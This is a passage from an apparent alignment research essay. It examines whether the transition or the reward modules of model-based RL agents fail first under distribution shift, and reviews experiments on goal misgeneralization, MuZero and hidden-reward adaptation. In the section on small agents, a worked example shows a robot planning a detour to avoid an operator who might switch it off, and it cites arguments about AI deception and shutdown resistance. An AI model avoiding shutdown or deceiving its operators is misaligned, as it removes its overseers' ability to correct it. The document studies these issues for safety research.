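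Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, give another reason to be cautious about such correlations. They split the error in predicted end states into a part common to all the plans being compared and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the common part. So a weak correlation between total dynamics error and performance doesn't show that the transition module's mistakes are harmless.

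Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated part of Schneider and colleagues' work with harder shifts. A robot arm had to pick up objects from a table. New objects and positions lowered returns by 4.7% on average. When the researchers changed the table's wood texture, which had been constant in training, the DreamerV3 agent with an encoder trained from scratch did worse than a random agent and tended to turn its camera away from the table. An agent with a partly fine-tuned pre-trained encoder lost only 28% of its return.

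These agents differed only in their encoders. In the agent that failed, the latent states for the new texture were clearly separate from those in training. The transition and reward modules probably both received unfamiliar input, so we can't infer from the collapse which of them generalizes further. The agent consistently looked away from the table, but this serves no obvious goal, so it's best to call it a capability failure.

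Two other studies link errors in judging outcomes to thin data. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared sources of reward for robots on a successful trajectory in an unfamiliar scene. A reward derived from a world model worked well, while a separately trained reward module performed worst, which the paper attributes to the module's lack of training on that scene. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) divided planning failures into errors about dynamics and errors about value, and found that value errors were frequent with only 100 training trajectories. In one case, the value function scored a task as finished although a green star was still in the wrong place. Both findings fit the coverage hypothesis, but they rest on examples rather than matched comparisons of modules.

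*RoboScape-R* also shows that a policy can fail to generalize even when its reward is correct. The policies were trained with a rule-based reward, which the simulator calculated from the true physical state. This reward was correct in both the familiar and unfamiliar scenes, but the policies failed in the unfamiliar ones. Some didn't lower the arm properly or place the object.

### Why reward modules are hard to measure

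When a planner uses a reward module to score imagined states, the module inherits the transition module's mistakes. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the resulting error into two parts. Let $z_t$ be the real latent state and $\hat z_t$ the imagined one. If the module's error on real states is at most $\varepsilon_R$, and its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then

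$$\left|\hat r(\hat z_t) - r(z_t)\right| \le L\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert + \varepsilon_R.$$

The first part comes from the transition module. If the imagined state drifts by a further $\varepsilon_T$ at each step, the total error over $H$ steps is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon_T\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} + H\varepsilon_R.$$

For PlaNet's 12 steps, that is $78L\varepsilon_T + 12\varepsilon_R$, so most of the measured reward error may come from the transition module.

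Scoring only real states avoids this but leaves out some of the states the planner uses. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, points out that a flawed transition module can produce states that never occur in the environment. Suppose the parcel robot's planner imagines the robot halfway through a closed door. The robot can never experience this state, so a reward function can assign it any value and still be correct in every reachable state. Talvitie found that planning with such a function can fail catastrophically. Combining learned transitions with the true reward in the component swap therefore has no unique result, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand how to score impossible states.

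Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents that plan by generating target states do not check whether those targets are feasible. Such an agent can appear to have the wrong goal when it is actually wrong about which states it can reach. Zhao added a component that rejects targets it estimates to be infeasible, which significantly improved the performance of several kinds of agent.

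### The results against the predictions

The table compares the main results with the predictions of each version of the thesis. None of the results properly tests the feedback version, because no study varied feedback about goals separately from feedback about dynamics. The self-correction version is also untested, because no agent kept learning about its surroundings while the reward was hidden.

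| Result | Relevant prediction | Mark | Could thin data explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents miss the moved coin and cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Free-parameter: errors favour a proxy | Fits, but largely by construction | Yes |
| The agent collects surplus keys (Langosco and colleagues) | Free-parameter: errors favour a proxy | Unclear, because a wrong value estimate would look the same | Yes |
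| The actor and critic learn different proxies (Langosco and colleagues) | None, since the predictions leave out the value module | No mark | Partly, but not why the two differ |
| Preferences are coherent and follow the training history (Brown and Young) | Free-parameter: errors favour a proxy, and retrained copies disagree more about reward than dynamics | Fits the first half and leaves the second untested | Partly, but not the bias towards shape |
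| More distinguishing levels correct the goal (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Coverage hypothesis: errors shrink with relevant data | Fits | Yes |
| Value functions help policies at test time (*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*) | Reverse thesis: judging outlasts acting | Fits loosely, with a policy in place of a transition module | Unclear |
| Reward errors track performance more closely than dynamics errors (Schneider and colleagues) | Simplicity: the module with the longer function fails first | No mark, because the errors aren't comparable or measured under a clear shift | Unclear |
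| A reward module fails in a new scene (*RoboScape-R*) | Coverage hypothesis: errors grow where data are thin | Fits | Yes |

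## What experiments show about transition models under shift

Researchers have tested transition modules under shift more often than reward modules. Transition modules frequently fail too, sometimes on tasks that contain only familiar elements.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues designed AnyGoal to test whether a transition model that learned from an expert pursuing one goal also works for other goals. The four original tasks are crossing between two rooms through a narrow gap, pushing a T-shaped block to a fixed position, inserting a peg into a slot, and moving a cube with a robot gripper. Eight new tasks use the same environments. Four involve only movement through free space, such as steering around the block without touching it, and four involve handling objects, such as pulling the peg out of the slot.

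The physics never changes, and only the combinations of positions, angles and actions are unusual.

Whether only the combinations of familiar values are new depends on which variables the experimenter lists. In one task, the gripper holds the cube by opposite edges instead of flat faces. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle each pass the familiarity check, but the angle between them, which determines how the fingers touch the cube, isn't on the list and is presumably new.

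The planner in AnyGoal resembles PlaNet's. It refines 300 candidate 25-step action sequences over 30 rounds, ranking them by how close their predicted final state is to a goal state that the experimenters supply. AnyGoal has no learned reward module, so it can show whether transition modules break but not whether they break before reward modules do.

### Predicting the expert instead of the action

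A transition module should predict what a given action does in a given state. Suppose that the expert in the recordings always takes the same action in the same state, $a = \pi(s)$. With $T$ as the true transition function, the module

$$\hat T(s, a) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

ignores the action it receives and still predicts every recorded step perfectly. If the parcel robot always turned left at the lift during training, a module can learn that the lift is followed by the left-hand corridor, whatever the steering command. A planner that uses this module to find out where a right turn leads will get the wrong answer.

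To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal representation $\phi$ changed:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a' \in A} \left\lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \right\rVert.$$

In all four environments, this sensitivity was lower in regions where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. The measurements come from a single model design, LeWorldModel. Low sensitivity can also be correct, since a robot wedged in a corner stays there whichever way it tries to drive. Computing the same quantity in the simulator would show how much sensitivity a correct model should have in each region.

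Hansen and Wang used a similar test on their video model. They shuffled the actions among the examples in a batch and counted the actions as ignored if this raised the prediction error by less than 10%. On ten tasks absent from training, shuffling raised the original model's error by only 12%. It raised the error by 142% after finetuning on 50 episodes of human play per task, by 100% after finetuning on recordings of random actions, and by 55% after finetuning on recordings in which the agent did nothing. So the model started to use its action input after finetuning on examples of what different actions do.

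The shortcut is a proxy in the transition module. "What the expert does here" matches "what this action does" in the recordings but stops matching it later, much as the end of the level stopped matching the coin's location in CoinRun. This is a problem for the free-parameter version of the thesis, which assumes that the plausible worlds that fit the training data mostly behave the same way in new situations, because that assumption may fail when the data come from a single expert.

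### Results with the true state supplied

The table gives the results for the three AnyGoal models that received the true state instead of images: a transformer in which the action adjusts the network's layers, a transformer that takes the action as an extra input, and a small generative model. Each cell lists their results in that order. The error ratio is a model's error five environment steps ahead, divided by its error on the original task.

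| New task | Handles objects? | Error ratio | Success on original task (%) | Success on new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a bent route in the two rooms | No | 0.05 / 1.03 / 0.01 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Steer around the block | No | 1.2 / 1.3 / 1.3 | 93 / 92 / 89 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Move the arm around the box with the slot | No | 1.5 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 74 / 71 / 71 | 92 / 89 / 81 |
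| Move the gripper and leave the cube alone | No | 14 / 30 / 0.1 | 30 / 21 / 25 | 95 / 58 / 79 |
| Lay the block over its goal, turned the opposite way | Yes | 476 / 116 / 70 | 93 / 92 / 89 | 71 / 67 / 54 |
| Push the block away from its goal | Yes | 52 / 13 / 20 | 93 / 92 / 89 | 81 / 81 / 76 |
| Pull the peg out | Yes | 54 / 20 / 3.6 | 74 / 71 / 71 | 17 / 25 / 19 |
| Hold the cube by its edges | Yes | 940 / 1,026 / 0.6 | 30 / 21 / 25 | 19 / 11 / 19 |

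Planning got worse on every task that involved handling objects and on none of the others. The increase in prediction error was a poor predictor of how much planning got worse. Success fell most when the arm had to pull out the peg, even though prediction error had grown much less there than with the edge grasp.

The success rates are hard to interpret because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the original ones. For example, leaving the cube alone is surely easier than moving it. All the published rates come from learned models, so measuring how much of each change is due to the transition module would require running the same planner with the true simulator on each task. If that planner also failed to pull out the peg most of the time, little of the drop would be due to the transition module.

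### Why prediction error and planning success come apart

Prediction error covers the whole path, while a planner only needs to find one sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and Nam and colleagues point out that free space offers many. This would explain why the two transformers moved the gripper to its target in 95% and 58% of attempts even though their errors had grown 14-fold and 30-fold.

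The cube task also shows that error ratios can mislead. On the original task, the first transformer's error was 0.000056 and the generative model's was about 0.052. If both use the same scaling of the state, the generative model was over 900 times less accurate, yet it succeeded in 25% of attempts, compared with 30% for the transformer. With the edge grasp, the transformer's error rose 940-fold to about 0.053, close to the generative model's error on the original task. Something other than prediction error must have limited both models on the original task. One candidate is the measure of distance to the goal, since the arrangement of the state variables may not suit the planner. The Sensorimotor World Model, which had to learn its own state from images, succeeded in 73% of attempts at the original cube task.

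Planning can also get worse when predictions improve. After Hansen and Wang finetuned their model on random actions, its predictions for the unfamiliar tasks became far more accurate, but its planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228, compared with 0.118 for random behaviour. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the fall may be due to chance.

Success on an undemanding task can also hide a transition module that has become very inaccurate.

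### When the encoder fails first

Models that work from images can also fail without predicting much worse. On the task of steering around the block, the models that received the true state succeeded almost every time. Of the five that received images, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% on the original task to 27%, DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%, and DriftWorld's from 43% to 0%. Their prediction errors hardly grew, and DriftWorld's shrank by 29%. DriftWorld plans by comparing pixels, and moving a small agent changes few of them, so a predicted image can be almost right but useless for deciding where to go.

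The Sensorimotor World Model did much better. It is also trained to predict which action was taken between two successive states, which encourages its encoder to keep information about whatever the actions affect. It matched or slightly exceeded its original success rate on all four free-space tasks, but its success rate still fell on all four contact tasks, for example from 70% to 24% on pulling out the peg.

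In the two-room environment, only the agent's position varies, so the new route produces no unfamiliar images. Three of the five image-based models still planned worse on that route. DriftWorld's error fell by 99%, but its success rate dropped from 90% to 73%. Nam and colleagues suspect that the learned states distort differences that matter for planning.

Hansen and Wang separate the encoder from the transition module more cleanly. In a failure they call perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a training maze before the model has predicted anything. To compensate, they finetuned different parts of the model on the same recordings of random actions. On a standard measure of image quality, finetuning only the transition module left its predictions for the new tasks 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Finetuning the encoder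 and decoder as well made the predictions 2.7 decibels better than that baseline. A researcher who looked only at the original model's predictions could easily have blamed the transition module for a failure in the encoder and decoder.

### What MuZero's model learns

Older studies of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, raise a further question about what a transition module has learned. MuZero plans by using a learned model to search through a tree of possible actions. It trains this model to predict only rewards, values and the actions that the search will favour. The model doesn't have to predict what the agent will see next, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help with those three predictions.

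*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* trained a separate decoder to turn MuZero's latent states back into images, which revealed some of what those states omit. In the game Chaser, the latent state for the current step contained the character's precise position, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. A version of MuZero that was also trained to reconstruct images preserved this information.

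The same study tested MuZero on new tasks for a robot arm whose dynamics stayed the same. After training on 10 tasks, the agent succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks and 26.5% on unseen ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. A poor world model could explain the low success on unseen tasks, but so could the difficulty of inferring a new task from only 15 frames of history. Training on image reconstruction barely changed the results on unseen tasks, which were 25.0% with 10 training tasks and 18.5% with 45. If missing detail in the world model had been the main obstacle, reconstruction would probably have helped more.

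He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model on unfamiliar behaviour in an unchanged environment. They trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}$, they compared the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicted with the rewards $r$ that the environment would have given:

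$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \left( r_{t+k} - \hat r_{t+k} \right) \right|.$$

The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. This hinders planning because a search can't find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

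He et al. then replaced the learned model with the true one. When the search treated all actions as equally promising at the start, planning with the learned model did much worse than planning with the true model on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. MuZero normally avoids this because its policy network directs the search towards actions the agent would usually take, for which the model is more accurate. An agent can therefore be highly competent even though its world model is reliable only for actions close to those it usually takes. The swap replaced predictions of the next state and of the reward together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the poor planning.

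*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero agents on a simplified version of Pac-Man in mazes they had never seen. Planning made up for small shifts when the model was good enough, but it didn't produce strong generalization on its own. MuZero's search also relies on learned value and policy networks, which can fail in a new maze even if the predicted transitions are right.

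### Learning about a world without a reward

One way to keep the reward from shaping the world model is to leave it out at first. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI systems explore 43 small grid worlds without any reward. They then tested how well both could fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule of the world had changed, and reach a given arrangement.

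The 517 human participants did better than all five AI systems on every kind of test. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each system had one attempt. The systems were language models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken them, and none of the five has a separate transition module.

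The systems' mistakes are still relevant to the self-correction version of the thesis, which relies on agents repairing their beliefs. Warrier and colleagues found that the systems sometimes recognized that their observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but kept using those rules to make predictions. The systems also rarely reset the environment to repeat an experiment, which people did often. A defender of the thesis can reasonably say that these weaknesses disappear as systems become more capable.

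### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured the transition, reward and value modules of one agent under the same shift. The closest work, *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examined two of these modules in the same agents and found that value errors tracked planning performance while transition errors did not. It attributes the value errors to a mismatch between the training data, which the planner collected, and the training targets, which used value estimates for actions chosen by the policy network. The agents created this shift themselves while the task stayed the same.

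Other researchers changed the reward in one part of an environment without changing the dynamics. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two deep model-based methods adapted poorly to such a change, as MuZero had in an earlier study. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same for PlaNet and its successor Dreamer, which had performed almost optimally before the change. If such agents keep their old data, it contradicts the new rewards, but if they discard it, their networks forget what they had learned about the rest of the environment.

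These agents kept receiving correct rewards, so correct feedback doesn't guarantee that a reward module will soon be accurate again. But the experiments changed only the reward, so they didn't test whether the transition model fails when the dynamics change. A complete study would have to vary both the reward and the dynamics, and run the eight component swaps for each shift.

### Two readings of a failing transition module

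The AnyGoal results can be read as evidence that transition modules don't generalize far. The models had the true state and the correct goal, yet planning got worse as soon as the new task involved handling objects. This counts against the simple prediction that the transition module keeps working under shift. It doesn't establish that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because the experimenters supplied the goal and only the transition module could fail. The moved-coin experiment has the opposite limitation, since only the learned goal could fail there.

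The other reading is that these agents never reached the competence that the thesis presupposes. Yudkowsky's item 21 applies only once capabilities generalize far, and a model that can't predict what happens when a gripper holds a familiar cube by its edges doesn't generalize that far. On this reading, the results are not evidence for or against the thesis.

Someone who defends the version in item 22 can't use the second reading, because that version applies once capabilities generalize "at all", as they do on the free-space tasks. An experimenter could test this version on those tasks by replacing the supplied distance measure with a learned module that judges how close a state is to a given goal. If that module worked as well on the new goals as the transition module did, the result would count against this version.

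To distinguish the two readings more generally, researchers would need a series of agents whose transition modules cope with increasingly large shifts. They could train each agent on more varied behaviour than the last, with similar coverage for both modules, and measure the largest shifts $\delta_C$ and $\delta_A$ at which capability and alignment still hold. If the first reading is right, $\delta_C$ should grow only about as far as the new data reach, and no gap should open between it and $\delta_A$. If the second is right and the thesis is true, a gap should open once $\delta_C$ is large. If $\delta_C$ became large and no gap opened, that would be evidence against the thesis.

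Defenders of the thesis would have to say beforehand what counts as large. They could require, for example, that an agent achieve 90% of the true simulator's success rate on all the contact tasks. Without a threshold, they could dismiss every failure of a transition module by saying the agent wasn't competent enough yet.

Both readings treat the transition module as knowledge, separate from the agent's objective. That is doubtful for these agents because a goal shaped what their transition modules learned. In AnyGoal, the expert's goal determined which actions the models were trained on in each state. In MuZero, the training objective determined which features of the world the model represented.

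An error in the transition model can look like a wrong goal. Suppose the parcel robot plans as MuZero does, but its transition module ignores the steering command at the lift. The search then rates all directions equally and follows the policy network, which has learned to turn left. The robot drives smoothly to the window desk, even though its reward module correctly favours the addressee, who has moved to the right. An observer would call this goal misgeneralization, but replacing the transition module with the true transition function could fix it.

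An experimenter can divide the agent more cleanly by training the transition module on reward-free exploration and having it predict everything the agent observes. The agent would be easier to interpret, but less like systems that learn about the world mainly while pursuing a goal or from records of people pursuing theirs.

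## Whether reinforcement-learning experiments can bear on the thesis

Even a complete study, with matched shifts and all eight component swaps, would only test a robot in an office or a gripper with a cube. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that master physics and bioengineering. Applying the results to those systems requires a bridging assumption, a premise that connects what happens in a small agent to what will happen in a much more capable one. There are several objections to any such assumption.

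### Small agents don't generalize far

The thesis applies once capabilities generalize far, and the transition models in AnyGoal don't meet that condition. Byrnes takes this objection further in a discussion under *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point when an AI starts open-ended learning on its own. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, without anybody giving them bigger brains or new training data. The language models of early 2025 had improved only because people kept supplying such things. So he considered the arguments about alignment after the turn "as yet untested" and thought nobody could settle them by observing those models, which are still closer to the turn than an agent in a maze is.

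A commenter answered that progress is gradual, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. This is reasonable for neighbouring models, but the gap between maze agents and superhuman scientists is much larger. If capability were a single number, a hundredfold increase would take about 48 such steps. A technique with an independent 98% chance of continuing to work at each step would have only a 38% chance of working through all of them.

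In item 21 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects his argument to hold for outer optimization loops, which repeatedly adjust a system according to its results, and he names gradient descent as well as natural selection. Gradient descent also trains the parcel robot, so if it corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals, we should be able to see this in a small network. So someone who derives the thesis from a general fact about gradient descent can't dismiss every experiment on it as irrelevant.

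But this reply covers only the cause. In item 15, Yudkowsky calls humans the one observed case of an outer loop producing general intelligence, and says their alignment broke fairly late in the process, after they had become generally intelligent. He could therefore accept that a small agent keeps its intended goal under every shift an experimenter tries, and still expect alignment to break later. Experiments on small agents can show whether the proposed cause operates, but not how large the gap becomes.

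### Frozen modules can't repair themselves

Many of the experiments stop all learning before the shift, which makes capabilities look more fragile than they would be in the systems the thesis describes. Experimenters can address this problem by letting the agent learn during the test.

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulation and then moved them to real robots, where the physics was different. They froze the encoder, reward and value modules and let only the transition module keep learning. With 15 to 30 minutes of real experience, the robots improved on two walking tasks and two object-handling tasks.

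Levy and colleagues argue that reward and value modules carry over more easily because they only have to rank states. For a robot inserting a peg, a state with the peg near the hole must score higher than one with the peg far away, but the exact scores don't matter. The transition module has to predict the effects of each action, and those effects differ between simulation and reality.

Knowledge of the task survived and knowledge of the dynamics needed repair, which looks like the reverse of the thesis. As with the waxed floor, though, anyone could have predicted which module would fail, because the peg had to go into the hole in both settings. The study does show that a transition module can recover quickly once it is allowed to learn, which is half of the self-correction version of the thesis. Testing the other half would require an agent whose goal has gone wrong.

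### Small agents have no reason to resist or deceive

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that many alignment problems won't appear at safe levels of capability. One example is an AI that behaves better than it otherwise would in order to deceive its programmers. If about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear before this one, then around half will first appear later. The resistance to shutdown that Soares expects would also come late, after the sharp left turn. A parcel robot doesn't represent the fact that it has operators.

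Yudkowsky suggests getting around this by deliberately producing the later problems early. This helps only if people foresee the problems, produce them all, and find solutions that still work on the real ones, which he thinks "sounds possibly kinda hard". Modular agents make at least one problem easier to produce early, because an experimenter can add a single fact to the transition module without changing the rest of the agent.

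Suppose the parcel robot's direct route to the addressee takes five steps and passes an operator, who switches the robot off on 30% of trips. A detour avoids the operator and takes two more steps. A delivery is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the transition module doesn't include the switch, the planner compares

$$10 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.56 \quad \text{(direct)}, \qquad 10 \times 0.9^6 \approx 5.31 \quad \text{(detour)},$$

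and the robot goes past the operator. Once the module includes the switch, the direct route is worth only $0.7 \times 6.56 \approx 4.59$, and the robot takes the detour. It will do so whenever the chance of being switched off is above 19%. The reward module is the same in both cases, so the avoidance must come from the better knowledge of the world. Changing one fact and nothing else is much harder in a large language model.

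This illustrates the cause that Soares proposes, although we could predict it from the arithmetic without an experiment. It doesn't show that training would fail to remove the avoidance, and it isn't evidence about deception, which requires an agent to represent what its operators believe. Yudkowsky expects training against a toy version of such behaviour to produce only local patches that would break in a superintelligence. If he's right, we learn less about advanced AI from stopping the robot's detours than from producing them.

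### The reward module may not be the goal

An agent can predict a reward without wanting it. Byrnes says that he doesn't want to take cocaine, and that any theory of reinforcement learning which predicts he does is wrong. Yudkowsky says in item 16 that even training hard on an exact objective doesn't create an AI that represents and pursues it. An experimenter who finds large errors in a reward module may therefore have learned nothing about the agent's goal.

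In a modular agent, an experimenter can test whether the reward module is part of the goal by raising its predictions for red desks, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the robot starts going to red desks. A robot that plans as PlaNet does will go to any red desk within its planning horizon if the change is large enough, because its planner chooses actions only by their predicted reward. If a trained actor chooses the actions, the robot's behavior won't change until the actor has retrained on the new predictions. In that agent, the reward module helps to cause the goal but isn't part of it. A study should report such a test before it counts reward errors as errors about the goal.

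The inference from these experiments to advanced AI is weak. A language model has no separate reward module that a planner consults before each answer, so any goals it has are in the same network that produces the answers. Using a reward module to predict how those goals will behave assumes that both fail in similar ways under distribution shift. The CoinRun results give reason to doubt that assumption, because the actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same reward.

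### Possible failures and frequent failures

An agent that ignores a moved coin shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often, because the experimenters looked for a setting in which it was likely. Testing more agents helps only a little. Brown and Young studied 190 different training histories, but any rate calculated from them would apply only to their mazes and objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also made the failure rarer by changing the training method, so that agents trained on the levels with the highest regret. Because the rate varies with the setting and the training method, one measured in a maze can't be applied to a company's next model.

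Evidence about a cause can transfer even though a rate doesn't. Let $F$ be the failure and $K$ the presence of a suspected cause, such as a lack of counterexamples in training. Then

$$P(F) = P(F \mid K)\,P(K) + P(F \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K).$$

Suppose agents fail 90% of the time when a particular cause is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. If the experimenter builds the cause into half of the environments, the overall failure rate is 50%. If the cause is present in only 5% of real cases, the real failure rate is 14%. The experiment's overall rate is far too high, but the experiment still correctly identifies the cause.

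The figures of 90% and 10% may also change in a larger system. Applying the result there requires assuming that the cause keeps working in the same direction. Brown and Young provide some evidence that such relationships can carry over, at least within mazes. Their method for predicting preferences from training histories also worked on types of history it had not been fitted to.

### The bridge that each version needs

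The objections affect the versions of the thesis differently. The table lists what an experiment on a small agent could test and what one would then have to assume about advanced AI.

| Version | What a small agent can test | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether reward errors persist when feedback on the reward is rare or wrong, and disappear when both modules get equally good feedback | Developers of advanced AI will get worse feedback on goals than on beliefs. |
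| Simplicity | Whether the module with the longer function to learn fails first at equal coverage | Large networks favour short descriptions in the same way, and the intended goal stays long even for an AI that understands people. |
| Free-parameter | Whether retrained copies disagree more about reward than about dynamics in situations equally unfamiliar to both modules | Real training leaves the goal about as open as the experiment did. |
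| Self-correction | Whether an agent that keeps learning repairs its transition module but not its reward module, even when clues about the goal are available | Updates by a training algorithm resemble an AI's own decisions about what to believe and want. |
| Reverse thesis | Whether the reward module ranks outcomes correctly after the transition module has stopped predicting them | Ranking outcomes in a simple task resembles judging what people want, and the AI doesn't seek out errors in its own judgement. |

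The feedback version's assumption is about companies and the people who rate their models, so one can investigate it without an agent. Yudkowsky supports it in item 20 by arguing that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their answers will have learned the errors too. An experimenter can simulate such a rater in a maze experiment, but only a study of actual raters can show how bad their errors are.

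The simplicity version takes less argument to connect to the experiments, because experimenters can measure a preference for short descriptions in both large and small networks. The self-correction version takes the most, but an experimenter can still test a simpler form of it by hiding the reward and letting the agent keep learning.

### An experiment with hidden rewards

The experiment would have five steps:

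1. Train the parcel robot in offices with various floors and various desks for the addressee, with the reward visible at every step.
2. Move it to offices where both the floor and the addressee's desk are unfamiliar, and match the strength of the two changes.
3. Hide the reward, but let the robot keep acting and let its modules keep learning from whatever it still observes.
4. At regular intervals, copy the agent and run the component swaps on the copy, to find each module's share of the lost return.
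5. Repeat the test with the reward visible, and again with both modules frozen.

The simulator still calculates the reward in step 3 and records it for the experimenter. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the same situation with a human supervisor. If the supervisor leaves, the agent sees no more rewards, but its task hasn't changed.

Suppose that after an hour the transition module's share of the loss has fallen from 0.40 to 0.05, while the reward module's share is still 0.30. This would look like a striking confirmation of the self-correction version, but it is true by construction. Let $D$ be the training data and $U$ the later record of states and actions without rewards. What happens in $U$ depends on the true transition function $T$ but not on the true reward function $R$. If the agent's beliefs about $T$ and $R$ were independent after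 training, then

$$p(R \mid D, U) = p(R \mid D), \qquad \text{while in general} \qquad p(T \mid D, U) \neq p(T \mid D).$$

Even an ideal learner would improve its beliefs about the floor but learn nothing about the reward, unless its beliefs about the two were connected, for instance through the encoder.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, make the same point by classifying problems. They call a problem unsolvable if no policy is best under every reward function that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. They call it hopeless if every policy is best under at least one of those functions, as when the agent never sees rewards. No experiment is needed to show that an agent can't reliably solve a hopeless problem.

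### Experiments that come close

In practice, a reward module can do well on an unsolvable problem by treating similar things alike. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a simulated robot to water dry plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. It earned about as much in the right half. They then added cacti to the right half, with a hidden penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different to it. The tendency to generalize that helped it water the dry plants in the right half also led it to water the cacti.

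Caution helped without any new rewards. The researchers trained 500 reward models and optimized the robot's policy for the worst five of every ten they sampled. The robot then watered its favourite type of unfamiliar plant a fifth as often, but it didn't become idle, since it watered familiar plants slightly more. This supports Millidge's view that an agent can handle uncertainty about outcomes by assuming the worst. But the robot had no transition module, so the experiment can't show which module would have failed first.

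In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) let a transition module learn while the reward was hidden. They trained DreamerV3 agents in simulation and then damaged the machines by locking a wheel on a rover, disabling three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters, and bending a robot's screwdriver by 15 degrees. Each agent had one hour to adapt, with its encoder and reward module frozen.

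Without adaptation, all the agents failed badly. Agents that could see the reward recovered almost to the level of agents retrained from scratch. Those that couldn't see it recovered quickly at first, but less fully, and then got worse, especially with the spacecraft and the screwdriver.

Orsula and colleagues think that the latent states drifted away from those the reward module had learned to score. This is plausible because the module's input includes a running memory of past steps, and the part of the model that computes this memory was still learning. If they are right, learning about the world damaged a goal that nobody had changed, whereas the self-correction version predicts only that a faulty goal stays faulty. But they didn't track the reward module's errors, so the policy may instead have learned to exploit errors that were already there.

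A different way of updating the transition module could help decide between these explanations. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) froze the whole world model and trained a small additional network to correct its predictions. The latent states keep their meaning, so the old reward module can still score them. About 17 minutes of driving data without rewards was enough to adapt a small robot car from simulation to a real track. If the damaged space robots stopped getting worse with this method, drift would be the likely cause. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes some other methods that also update the encoder during use. In a hidden-reward experiment, this could either repair or corrupt the reward module's input.

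The intended task stayed the same throughout the experiments with space robots and the robot car, so they show how a goal survives while an agent relearns the dynamics, but not whether a goal that has become wrong gets corrected.

### Adding clues about the goal

The hidden-reward experiment becomes a real test if the agent can learn about the goal in some other way. It might see demonstrations, receive instructions, or watch what others do. Suppose the robot sees colleagues take letters to the addressee's new desk. These observations $V$ are more likely under some reward functions than others, so an ideal learner would now change its beliefs about the reward:

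$$p(R \mid D, U, V) \propto p(R \mid D)\; p(V \mid R, D, U).$$

Suppose the ideal learner starts out 90% confident that the window desk matters and 10% confident that the addressee does. If each delivery it sees is four times as likely when the addressee matters, its confidence that the addressee matters rises to 64% after two deliveries and 88% after three. The experimenter can compare the robot's reward module with this learner.

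The robot should see colleagues making deliveries during training, while rewards are still visible. Its reward module can then learn that their behaviour indicates where rewards are, though it may rely on the window desk instead. Training has to include enough offices where these two clues point to different places, because otherwise too little data could explain a failure. If the experimenter instead wrote a rule that fits the reward module to the colleagues' behaviour, the repair would work by construction, so the experiment must not include such a rule.

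A probe can show whether the information reached the agent at all.

| Latent state contains the addressee's new desk | Reward module favours that desk | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The goal was repaired without rewards, which counts against the self-correction version. |
| Yes | No | The agent has the information but doesn't use it in its goal, which supports the self-correction version if coverage was equal. |
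| No | No | The information never arrived, so the result is no evidence either way. |
| No | Yes | The probe probably missed something. |

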